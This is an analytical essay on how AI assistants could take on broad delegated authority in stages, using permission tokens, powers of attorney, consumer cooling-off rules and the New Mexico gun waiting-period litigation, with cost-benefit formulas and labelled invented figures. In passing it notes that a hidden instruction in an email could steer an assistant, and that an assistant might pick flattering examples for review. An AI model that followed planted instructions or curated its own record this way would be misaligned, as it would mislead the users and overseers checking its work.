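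Existing technology can already support delayed permissions. The JSON Web Token, a widely used format for digital credentials, has optional fields for an expiry time and a "not before" time. Dana's bank could issue a credential in week one that doesn't work until week five and stops working after week eight. If the assistant tried to pay an invoice in week three, the bank would refuse, whether the assistant had misread its instructions or a scammer had tricked it.

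If Dana forgets about a "not before" time, the authority starts anyway. The bank could instead hold the first payment until it has a recorded confirmation from her. Ibrahim and Li want systems to check this sort of condition at the moment of use. They also require authority to narrow as agents pass it on. If her assistant delegates work to a bookkeeping agent, that agent should get access only to the invoices it needs.

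Ibrahim and Li support their design with formal proofs and with speed tests on large artificial permission systems. These can show that a system enforces its rules efficiently, but not whether Dana has chosen sensible rules.

### Enough friction, but not too often

Tomašev and colleagues want assistants to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and then challenge the user or ask a person to verify it. AI models generally comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. This gives them a very wide "zone of indifference", a term the paper borrows from research on organizations for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking.

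People who supervise agents can also slip into approving whatever appears. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making supervisors think, for instance by requiring them to justify a decision. But they also warn of alarm fatigue, in which frequent and often false alarms teach people to ignore all alarms. They therefore propose letting tasks through smoothly when the stakes or the uncertainty are low, and demanding more effort when uncertainty is high or something unforeseen happens.

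Read literally, this rule would allow Dana's request because, although the stakes are high, there is hardly any uncertainty about what she wants. The separate requirement to confirm irreversible actions would apply to some of the resulting actions later, though she has asked the assistant to stop confirming things. Novelty is probably a better trigger than uncertainty for grants of authority. The assistant would check with Dana the first time she gives it a new kind of power, however clear her request.

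A staged handover needs very few interruptions. If the assistant handles 20 emails each working day, approving every one would mean 800 approvals in eight weeks. Handing over authority in stages might need four decisions in that time, and Dana could spend ten minutes on each.

Those ten minutes have to give Dana some real control. Tomašev and colleagues caution against the "moral crumple zone", where a person has little power over the outcome and is there to take the blame. Dana would be in that position if she approved each stage based on a reassuring summary, and the provider later cited her approvals when a payment went wrong.

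### What powers of attorney get right

People have handed over their affairs for centuries, and the law has several ways to slow the process. A power of attorney is a document that lets one person, the attorney, act for another in legal or financial matters.

In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney remains valid if the person who made it loses mental capacity. An independent person has to certify that she understands it and that nobody is pressuring her. The attorney can't use it until a public office has registered it, which commonly takes two months or more and includes a four-week period for objections. An ordinary power of attorney, which somebody might make before going abroad, needs no registration and can start on signing, but it ends if the person who made it loses capacity.

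The heavier procedure applies to authority that may continue when its owner can no longer supervise it. By that standard, the most serious part of Dana's request is the instruction to stop asking, because she will still be mentally capable but is choosing not to supervise. An assistant could reasonably accept broad powers quickly from someone who reads a weekly report, and much more slowly from someone who wants no reports.

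Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), which many US states have adopted, a general grant of authority doesn't include certain drastic powers, such as making gifts or changing who inherits, unless the document expressly names them. An assistant could treat "take over everything" the same way, and not cut Dana's rates, borrow money or drop a client unless she had named those powers.

Some powers of attorney take effect only after a stated event, usually incapacity. These "springing" powers avoid giving anyone authority before it is needed, but someone has to establish that the event has happened, and a bank may refuse to act until it sees proof. Dana could set a condition that a computer can check, such as "If I haven't answered by noon on Friday, renew at the current rate or higher." An assistant couldn't apply a condition like "if I'm overwhelmed" nearly as reliably.

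The comparison has limits, because an attorney is a person. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists reasons why delegating to software is different. A human delegate can be questioned and punished, while software carries no responsibility unless somebody assigns it. Software also produces work faster than people can check it, and it sounds about equally confident whether or not it is right, whereas a person will often admit to being unsure. Outsiders can also steer software through whatever it reads. A client could hide an instruction in an email, and an assistant with permission to sign might follow it.

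Dykstra writes about computer security and argues from general principles rather than measurements. But these differences suggest giving an assistant narrower powers than a trusted sister would get, at least until a provider accepts liability for its mistakes.

Under the American act, people who don't know that a power of attorney has ended can generally still rely on it if they deal with the attorney in good faith. If Dana's clients are used to settling things with her assistant, she should tell them when she withdraws its authority.

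### Dana's first eight weeks

On Tuesday night, the assistant tells the user it will start on her inbox and tax return now, and will draft replies without sending them. It asks whether anything is due this week. She mentions the client who wants an answer about a renewal by Friday, so the assistant treats the renewal as a separate task and shows her a draft on Wednesday.

She also agrees to some limits, similar to those in Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*. Approving one message doesn't approve later ones, and setting a budget limits spending without authorizing it. The schedule below is an example, and the right length for each stage would depend on the risk.

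| Weeks | What the assistant may do | What Dana checks | What she decides at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read and sort email, draft replies, prepare the tax return | All 40 drafts | Whether it may send routine email |
| 2–4 | Also send routine email that doesn't mention price | 20 sent messages a week, picked at random | Whether it may make small payments |
| 5–6 | Also pay existing suppliers, up to £200 each and £600 a week | Payments against her bank statement | Whether to keep, raise or lower the caps |
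| 7–8 | Also prepare contract renewals for her to sign | Three current renewals and 30 old ones | Whether it may sign renewals, and whether to renew its other powers |

Suppose Dana sends 36 of the 40 drafts unchanged in the first week and adjusts the tone of three. The remaining draft offers a client 10% off to settle a minor complaint. She would never have offered that, but she hadn't thought to forbid it. The following Tuesday, she lets the assistant send routine email without her approval, except for anything about price.

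By the end of week four, she has checked 60 sent messages and found no serious mistake. The error rate could still be as high as 5%, which is tolerable for messages that confirm appointments and acknowledge receipts, but not for payments. For payments, she relies mainly on the caps, which limit her losses from unwanted payments to £600 a week however badly the assistant behaves, provided the bank enforces them.

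Contracts remain difficult because there are so few of them to judge the assistant by. The assistant can add to its record by going through 30 renewals from previous years and saying what it would have done, without seeing how Dana replied. Comparing the answers takes her little time, since she has already made those decisions. If all 30 are acceptable, the error rate could still be almost 10%. That is much better than the 63% that is possible after only three current renewals, but still too high for the assistant to sign unsupervised.

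The assistant should still ask her in week eight, and show her how little the record contains. If it never asked, the staged handover would amount to a refusal. She might let it renew contracts with existing clients at the current rate or higher, for no more than a year, and keep everything else for herself. She might also decide that she likes signing her own contracts now that the inbox is under control.

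The checks would take her a little over three hours in total: about a minute for each draft in the first week, 10 to 20 minutes a week afterwards, and four short decisions. A settled user would spend those hours confirming what she already believed and would wait two months for the last power, though she would have had help from the first night.

### Do small steps only build a habit?

Agreeing to small requests can also make people more likely to agree to a large one. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without Pressure*, asked Californian householders to put a big, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Later reviews of this "foot-in-the-door" technique found much smaller effects on average, though mostly in the same direction.

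By week eight, Dana will have said yes three times and may think of herself as someone who delegates. She will also have stopped reading routine email, so she'll know less about her clients than she did at the start. Claude Code's users approved fewer actions individually over time, even without a schedule prompting them to grant more authority. A provider that wanted as much access as possible might well choose this staged design.

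The main reply is that a stage gives the user information that waiting alone would not. Dana learned about the 10% discount because the assistant was doing her work, and the mistake did her no harm at that point.

That reply holds only if she uses the information. Setting the criteria in week one helps, because she then judges the record by a standard she chose before she got used to the arrangement. Choosing the messages at random also helps, since an assistant that picks its own examples may pick flattering ones. In week eight, she could be asked which of these powers she would give the assistant today if it had none of them.

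A provider could also check whether users are deciding or merely going along by comparing those whose assistant made a serious mistake during a stage with those whose assistant didn't. The first group should be noticeably less willing to allow the next step. If both groups agree equally often, the stages are building commitment without much reflection, and the provider should redesign them before anyone reaches the contracts.

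## How long should the wait be, who may skip it, and who should set it?

Under the staged schedule, Dana gets help on the first night but waits about two months before the assistant may sign anything. A provider could instead grant the power to sign after a single fixed wait. To decide whether that wait is worthwhile, the provider has to compare the losses it prevents with the losses it causes.

### When does a wait pay?

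Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to take over their contracts, 100 of them are making a mistake, and a week's wait stops 40 of those mistaken handovers. If each would have cost the person $3,000, the wait saves $120,000.

The delay also costs each of the 1,000 people $40 on average, in late replies and work they have to do themselves, which comes to $40,000. And 45 of the 900 settled users never complete the handover, perhaps because they missed the message asking them to confirm. Each loses help worth $1,000, which adds $45,000. The total cost is $85 per request, compared with savings of $120.

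In general, a wait pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × a × V

On the left, p is the share of requests that are mistaken handovers, d is the share of those handovers that the wait stops, and L is the loss avoided by stopping one. On the right, c is the average loss from the delay, a is the share of settled users who give up, and V is what each of them loses.

Camerer and colleagues' test, described earlier, combines all the harms to settled users into one figure. Separating delay from giving up helps because they have different remedies. A one-tap confirmation should lead fewer users to give up, while having the assistant do their urgent tasks during the wait reduces the harm from delay.

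If each mistake cost $1,000 instead of $3,000, the wait would save only $40 per request and still cost $85. It breaks even when each mistake costs $2,125. The share of requests that are mistaken matters just as much. The wait is worthwhile if that share is above about 7% at $3,000 per mistake, or above 20% at $1,000.

The provider should apply this test to each power separately. If a mistake in sorting Dana's inbox would cost her $20, the wait would save an average of 80 cents per request, too little to justify any delay. Other safeguards also affect the result. If a spending cap reduced the average loss from $3,000 to $1,000, the wait would no longer prevent enough loss to justify the delay, so it makes sense to add caps first and then check whether a wait is still worthwhile.

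### How the answer changes with length

A longer wait probably stops more mistakes, but with diminishing returns. One night may be enough for Dana to calm down, and a month would stop few panicked decisions that a week would not. Some bad decisions also outlast any reasonable wait. Maine introduced a 72-hour wait for gun purchases after a mass shooting, but the killer had bought the gun he used more than three months earlier, as the Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup* (2026) points out in its criticism of the law.

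The cost of delay rises with every day, but not smoothly. For Dana, it jumps on Friday, when the client's offer lapses.

Some people will give up as soon as there is a second step, even if it comes ten minutes later. As the wait gets longer, the number who give up should rise more slowly, as people forget or make other arrangements.

The table uses invented figures for five wait lengths. It keeps the earlier assumptions that 10% of requests are mistaken and that a settled user who gives up loses $1,000.

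| Length | Mistakes stopped (d) | Cost of delay (c) | Settled users who give up (a) | Net gain if a mistake costs $3,000 | Net gain if a mistake costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 10% | $1 | 1% | $20 | $0 |
| One night | 25% | $6 | 2% | $51 | $1 |
| Three days | 34% | $15 | 3% | $60 | −$8 |
| One week | 40% | $40 | 5% | $35 | −$45 |
| Thirty days | 45% | $170 | 15% | −$170 | −$260 |

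At $3,000 per mistake, a week's wait passes the test but is still too long. Extending the wait from one night to three days saves another $27 and costs another $18, but extending it from three days to a week saves another $18 and costs another $43.

The best length is where one more day would add as much cost as benefit. If d, c and a change smoothly with the length t, this is where

p × L × d′(t) = c′(t) + (1 − p) × V × a′(t)

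Here d′(t), c′(t) and a′(t) are the rates at which the three quantities rise as the wait gets longer. The provider must also check that the total gain is positive, because even the best wait may be worse than none. Where costs jump, as Dana's do on Friday, the best wait may end just before the jump. At $1,000 per mistake, one night is the best of the five but gains only a dollar, which is hardly enough to justify building the feature.

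The wait could also match the time a particular task takes. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Ortega v. Lujan Grisham* (Tymkovich, 2025), California's first gun waiting period, in 1923, lasted one day so that officials could check the buyer's background. Until the 1990s, no gun waiting-period law made buyers wait longer than the check needed. Dana's wait might last as long as the assistant takes to draft replies to a few of her clients.

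### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have measured any of the six quantities for broad delegation to an AI assistant. The share of requests that are mistaken matters most, and 10% is not a cautious guess. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, about one in 5,500 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. If mistaken handovers were that rare, each would have to cost about $1.25 million for the week's wait to be worthwhile. The true rate for handovers is probably much higher than in those chats, but 10% would be about 550 times higher.

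The share of mistakes that a wait prevents is also a guess. The closest experiments used waits of minutes, hours or a day, and the stakes were low.

The evidence on how many people give up comes from other fields. In Harrison's survey and the rebate study, most people never took the extra step. If 20% of settled users gave up instead of 5%, the wait would cost $220 per request and would break even only if each mistake cost $5,500. The follow-up survey described earlier would measure how many settled users give up.

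A provider could use refunds, disputes and users' own reports to estimate the losses, though it is hard to put a price on offending a client. Measuring how many mistakes the wait stops is harder and would require a randomized trial like the one outlined earlier. Until somebody runs one, a short wait seems the safer guess, because it should catch many of the decisions people make in a panic while inconveniencing users relatively little. The provider could also assign some users a one-night wait and others a three-day wait, and see whether the longer one works better.

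### Emergencies in consumer law

American law lets people waive some cooling-off rights in an emergency, usually through a written statement in their own words. These include the three-day rights to cancel home-secured loans and doorstep sales, both listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Statutes Allowing Consumers "Cooling Off" Periods to Rescind Contracts* (1997). Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a borrower can waive the right to cancel a loan if she needs the money for a genuine personal financial emergency. She must sign and date a description of the emergency, and lenders generally may not give her a printed form for it. The FTC's doorstep rule has a similar exception for a buyer who contacted the seller about an urgent need, such as an emergency repair, and the buyer must write the statement by hand.

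Without these requirements, a salesman could slip a waiver in among the other papers. Congress was stricter with credit repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit records. Their customers also get three business days to cancel, and any waiver of that right is void.

Regulation Z also makes most mortgage borrowers wait three business days between receiving the final figures and completing the loan. They can waive this wait in an emergency too, and the regulation's example is a foreclosure sale that would otherwise take place before the wait ended. Dana's renewal raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

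An emergency can also shorten a wait without removing it. Under the Medicaid sterilization rule, a premature birth or emergency abdominal surgery can reduce the usual 30-day wait to 72 hours.

A provider could copy these rules by asking Dana to type a waiver saying what is urgent and when it is due. But an AI assistant can easily write a convincing account of an emergency. The provider would have to stop its assistant from drafting the waiver, and she could still ask another chatbot. The waiver would be better evidence if it named something the assistant could check, such as the client's email with the Friday deadline.

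According to the Congressional Research Service, the loan rules also exempt draws on a credit line already secured on the borrower's home, so the borrower gets no new right to cancel with each draw. By the same reasoning, a user who has already given an assistant access to one email account could add a second without waiting, but would still have to wait before giving it the power to sign contracts.

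### New Mexico's seven-day wait

In May 2024, New Mexico began requiring a seven-day wait for most gun purchases. A retired law enforcement officer named Ortega, who already owned several guns, bought a handgun the day the rule took effect. He passed a background check immediately but still had to wait. He and Rebecca Scott, another buyer who had to wait, sued.

In August 2025, the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for New Mexico and neighbouring states, held by two votes to one that the law was probably unconstitutional. Writing for the majority, Tymkovich stressed that buyers had to wait even if their need was urgent, they were in danger, or they already had a background check or security clearance. He acknowledged evidence that waits save lives, but held that the right to bear arms includes a right to acquire them. He also held that courts may not decide the scope of that right by weighing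 harms against benefits, which rules out the sort of calculation in the table above.

Judge Scott Matheson dissented because he thought the court should have followed its recent decision upholding Colorado's minimum age of 21 for buying a gun (Masciocchi and Robbins, 2025, *Tenth Circuit Holds That Seven-Day Waiting Period for Firearms Purchases Likely Violates…*). He saw the wait as a modest delay under a clear rule that left no room for discretion. He also relied on the trial court's finding that the law would probably save about 37 lives a year, which the plaintiffs had not challenged on appeal (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *7-Day "Cooling-Off" Period for Gun Purchases Struck Down by Tenth Circuit Panel*).

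The law exempted some buyers and sales, including dealers, law enforcement officers, concealed-carry permit holders and sales within a family. Matheson thought the exemption for permit holders made sense because they had already passed background checks and completed safety training. The Office of the Governor of New Mexico objected that the majority had wrongly described the law as applying to "everyone". But the exemptions also hurt the state's case, because Tymkovich cited them, along with the law's coverage of private sales, as reasons it was not an ordinary condition on commercial sales.

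The appeals court declined to rehear the case, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Judge strikes down New Mexico's seven-day gun sale waiting period*. *New Mexico Gun Waiting Period Law Struck Down*, from the shooting site AccurateShooter, dates the refusal to 22 December 2025. On 27 August 2026, the trial judge, James Browning, gave final judgment for Ortega and Scott. Searchlight New Mexico reports that he disagreed with the appeals court but considered himself bound by its decision. His order protected only the two plaintiffs. The governor's office said it would almost certainly appeal, according to KANW's *Federal judge rules against New Mexico's 7-day waiting period for gun purchases* (2026).

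Gun-rights groups and businesses then brought another case to extend the ruling to everyone else. On 19 November, one of the groups announced in a press release that the state had agreed to an injunction against enforcing the wait (reposted in JPFO's *New Mexico Agrees to Halt Enforcement of Firearms Purchase Waiting Period*, 2026). Edwards reported five days later that the court had halted the wait (*New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court*, 2026).

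Other courts disagree about whether such waits are constitutional. In April 2026, the First Circuit let Maine enforce its 72-hour wait for gun purchases, reasoning that the Second Amendment protects having and carrying guns but doesn't directly cover buying them.

The New Mexico ruling rests on a constitutional right. Dana has no constitutional right to make a company's assistant take over her contracts tonight, and the Constitution restrains governments rather than private companies. Tymkovich acknowledged that courts had upheld some waits even for constitutional rights, including waits before abortion and sterilization. He also cited cases suggesting that any wait needs exceptions for emergencies.

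The case is still useful because its judges disagreed over whether a wait should apply to everyone. Tymkovich contrasted New Mexico's law with old laws that disarmed drunk people only until they sobered up. An assistant modeled on those old laws would delay only users who seemed panicked. But it would have to judge Dana's state of mind from a few lines of text, and she could learn to sound calm. Matheson preferred a uniform rule, which avoids that problem but delays people who plainly don't need a wait.

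A provider could base the rule on the request instead of the person. Anyone giving an assistant the power to sign contracts for the first time would have to wait, whatever the hour and however calm they seemed. The provider could allow a few exemptions that don't depend on judging anyone's mood.

### Which exemptions would leave the rule intact?

A good exemption lets many settled users skip the wait, but few people who are making a mistake. If the assistant let anybody skip the week's wait by saying the request was urgent, people in a panic would be especially likely to say so. The table compares this exemption with one for people who have already used the assistant for the same kind of work. It starts from the earlier figures, with a loss of $3,000 per mistake, and the shares who skip are again invented.

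| Exemption | Mistaken users who skip | Settled users who skip | Saving per request | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | $120 | $85 |
| Urgency, on the user's word | 60% | 30% | $48 | $58 |
| Relevant experience | 10% | 50% | $108 | $44 |

With the urgency exemption, the wait is no longer worthwhile, because most of the people it was meant to protect skip it. The experience exemption makes the wait more worthwhile than it would be with no exemption. This comparison slightly undervalues the urgency exemption because it assumes that delay harms everyone equally, when people with real emergencies lose more by waiting. But the assistant can meet most of their need by exempting the urgent task instead of the whole handover. For example, if a client needs a renewal by Friday, the assistant can handle it right away and still wait before accepting authority to sign next year's.

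Experience should let someone skip the wait only if it is relevant. Ortega already owned guns, so making him wait for another could do little to keep him from using one. Dana might qualify after reviewing a reasonable number of the assistant's draft renewals, but having an old account shouldn't count.

The provider could also let people choose in advance whether to wait. In March, Dana might tell the assistant that she runs her own business, knows what she is doing and never wants to wait. Under the model of present bias, her choice deserves some weight because she makes it when skipping the wait would bring no immediate relief. The exemption should take effect only after a day or two, as when a gambler raises a deposit limit. Otherwise, she could grant it to herself at 11:39 on the night she wants to skip the wait. She should also be able to choose a longer wait, which could start immediately.

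Letting users waive the wait in advance can easily make the rule ineffective if the provider asks at the wrong moment. During sign-up, many people would tick a box marked "skip all waiting periods", along with the terms and conditions, just to get to the next screen. It would be better to ask in a separate message after a month or so, when the user knows what the assistant does, and to let the exemption lapse after a year.

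A provider should track how many people use each exemption and how many of them later regret the handover. Suppose nine in ten users skip the wait. If they regret their handovers more often than those who wait, the exemption probably covers the wrong people. If they regret them less often, the remaining tenth may be waiting without benefit, unless the wait prevented mistakes they would otherwise have made.

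### Who should set the wait?

Dana has the strongest claim to choose. A wait she sets for herself overrides nobody, and she knows her deadlines and bad habits better than anyone else. But people seldom plan for a problem they haven't had yet. Dana set no wait in March, and the people most likely to make a midnight request may be too busy to open the settings. A provider could ask every new user to pick a length when they first connect something important, such as a bank account, with no default selected.

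The developer can see what happens across many handovers, so it is best placed to estimate the quantities in the formula and to adjust the wait when the evidence changes. But a company that earns more when people delegate more will be tempted to make the wait too short, and one that fears lawsuits may make it too long.

Developers' published rules for their models allow a wait but don't require one. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should respect people's decisions about their own lives and accept reliance that they would endorse on reflection. When a legal activity is dangerous only to the person asking, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. This is a reason not to make Dana wait long. The constitution also says the best time to stop and ask a human is usually just before a destructive action, which suggests confirming the signature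 rather than the original grant.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) is more specific about standing authority. An assistant with a lot of autonomy must keep to a scope agreed with the user, including which goals it may pursue and what side effects are acceptable. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the assistant stops unless the user renews it. The time limit would help Dana in two months, when she has forgotten what she agreed to, but it wouldn't delay the start. The Model Spec's guidance on reliance is mostly about emotional dependence and isolation, which are different from relying on an assistant for bookkeeping.

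No developer or law appears to require a waiting period before an assistant accepts broad delegation. The closest legal requirements apply to other things, such as cancelling purchases or registering powers of attorney.

Imposing a wait is simpler for employers. If Dana were a bookkeeper who wanted an assistant to take over her company's payments, the money and the authority would belong to the company. It could make her wait, or require a colleague's approval, without interfering in her private affairs. Many companies already require two people to approve large payments. But an employer trying to cut costs might push staff to delegate faster than they think wise, so staff should also be able to ask for a slower handover. These safeguards don't help people who work for themselves, because they have no employer to provide them.

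A law could cover every assistant at once, which no single provider can do. But legislators would have to set the length of the wait without knowing how many handovers are mistaken, and laws are slow to change. New Mexico's governor signed the waiting period law for gun purchases in March 2024. Searchlight New Mexico reports that after the appeals court's ruling in August 2025, gun shops still didn't know whether they could stop imposing the wait, and an industry group advised them to continue. In January 2026, *Attorney General Guidance* (Torrez and Allen, 2026) said that the wait was still enforceable.

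For now, it seems better for the law to require measures that would be useful however long the wait is. It could make providers offer immediate revocation, let users set their own wait, and publish how many people complete, abandon and regret their handovers. If those figures showed that many people were making serious mistakes, legislators would have a better basis for setting a minimum wait. They would also need to allow for urgent tasks, or they would repeat the problem that Tymkovich identified in New Mexico.

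### What if people use another assistant?

A wait imposed by one provider protects only the people who stay. Suppose 30% of those making a mistake respond to the week's wait by switching to an assistant that accepts immediately. The saving falls from $120 to $84 per request, just below the $85 cost if that cost stays the same. If the other assistant also has weaker safeguards and each of those mistakes costs another $1,000, the saving falls to $54. The people who switched, whom the wait was meant to protect, would then be worse off than if there had been no wait.

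No one knows how many people would switch assistants to avoid the wait. Setting up a new one at midnight takes some effort, because it means reconnecting an inbox and a bank account. But an assistant already on Dana's phone might need only a few taps, which is far easier than driving to another state to avoid a waiting period for a gun.

A cautious provider also faces commercial pressure because users can switch to a competitor. Erik Rasmussen, who owns a gun shop in Albuquerque, told Searchlight New Mexico that the state's waiting period had put off some buyers and lost him sales to out-of-state customers who wouldn't return to collect their guns. His shop later joined the second lawsuit, so he has an interest in emphasising the losses. Still, an AI company would have similar reasons to worry about losing customers, and it could drop its wait without going to court.

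A cautious provider would do better to give people a reason to stay than to make it harder to leave. Making it harder would keep people with a provider they disliked, and the provider would profit from trapping them. Dana is less likely to look elsewhere if the assistant starts on her tax return immediately and asks about contracts the next morning than if it tells her to come back in a week.

Banks and email companies could also impose the wait. If Dana's bank made any new agent wait one night before making payments, the delay would apply whichever assistant she chose. But the bank would see only the payments, so a less cautious assistant could still agree to a lower rate by email. A bank that offers its own assistant might also use the delay against competitors, so the same wait should apply to its assistant and theirs.
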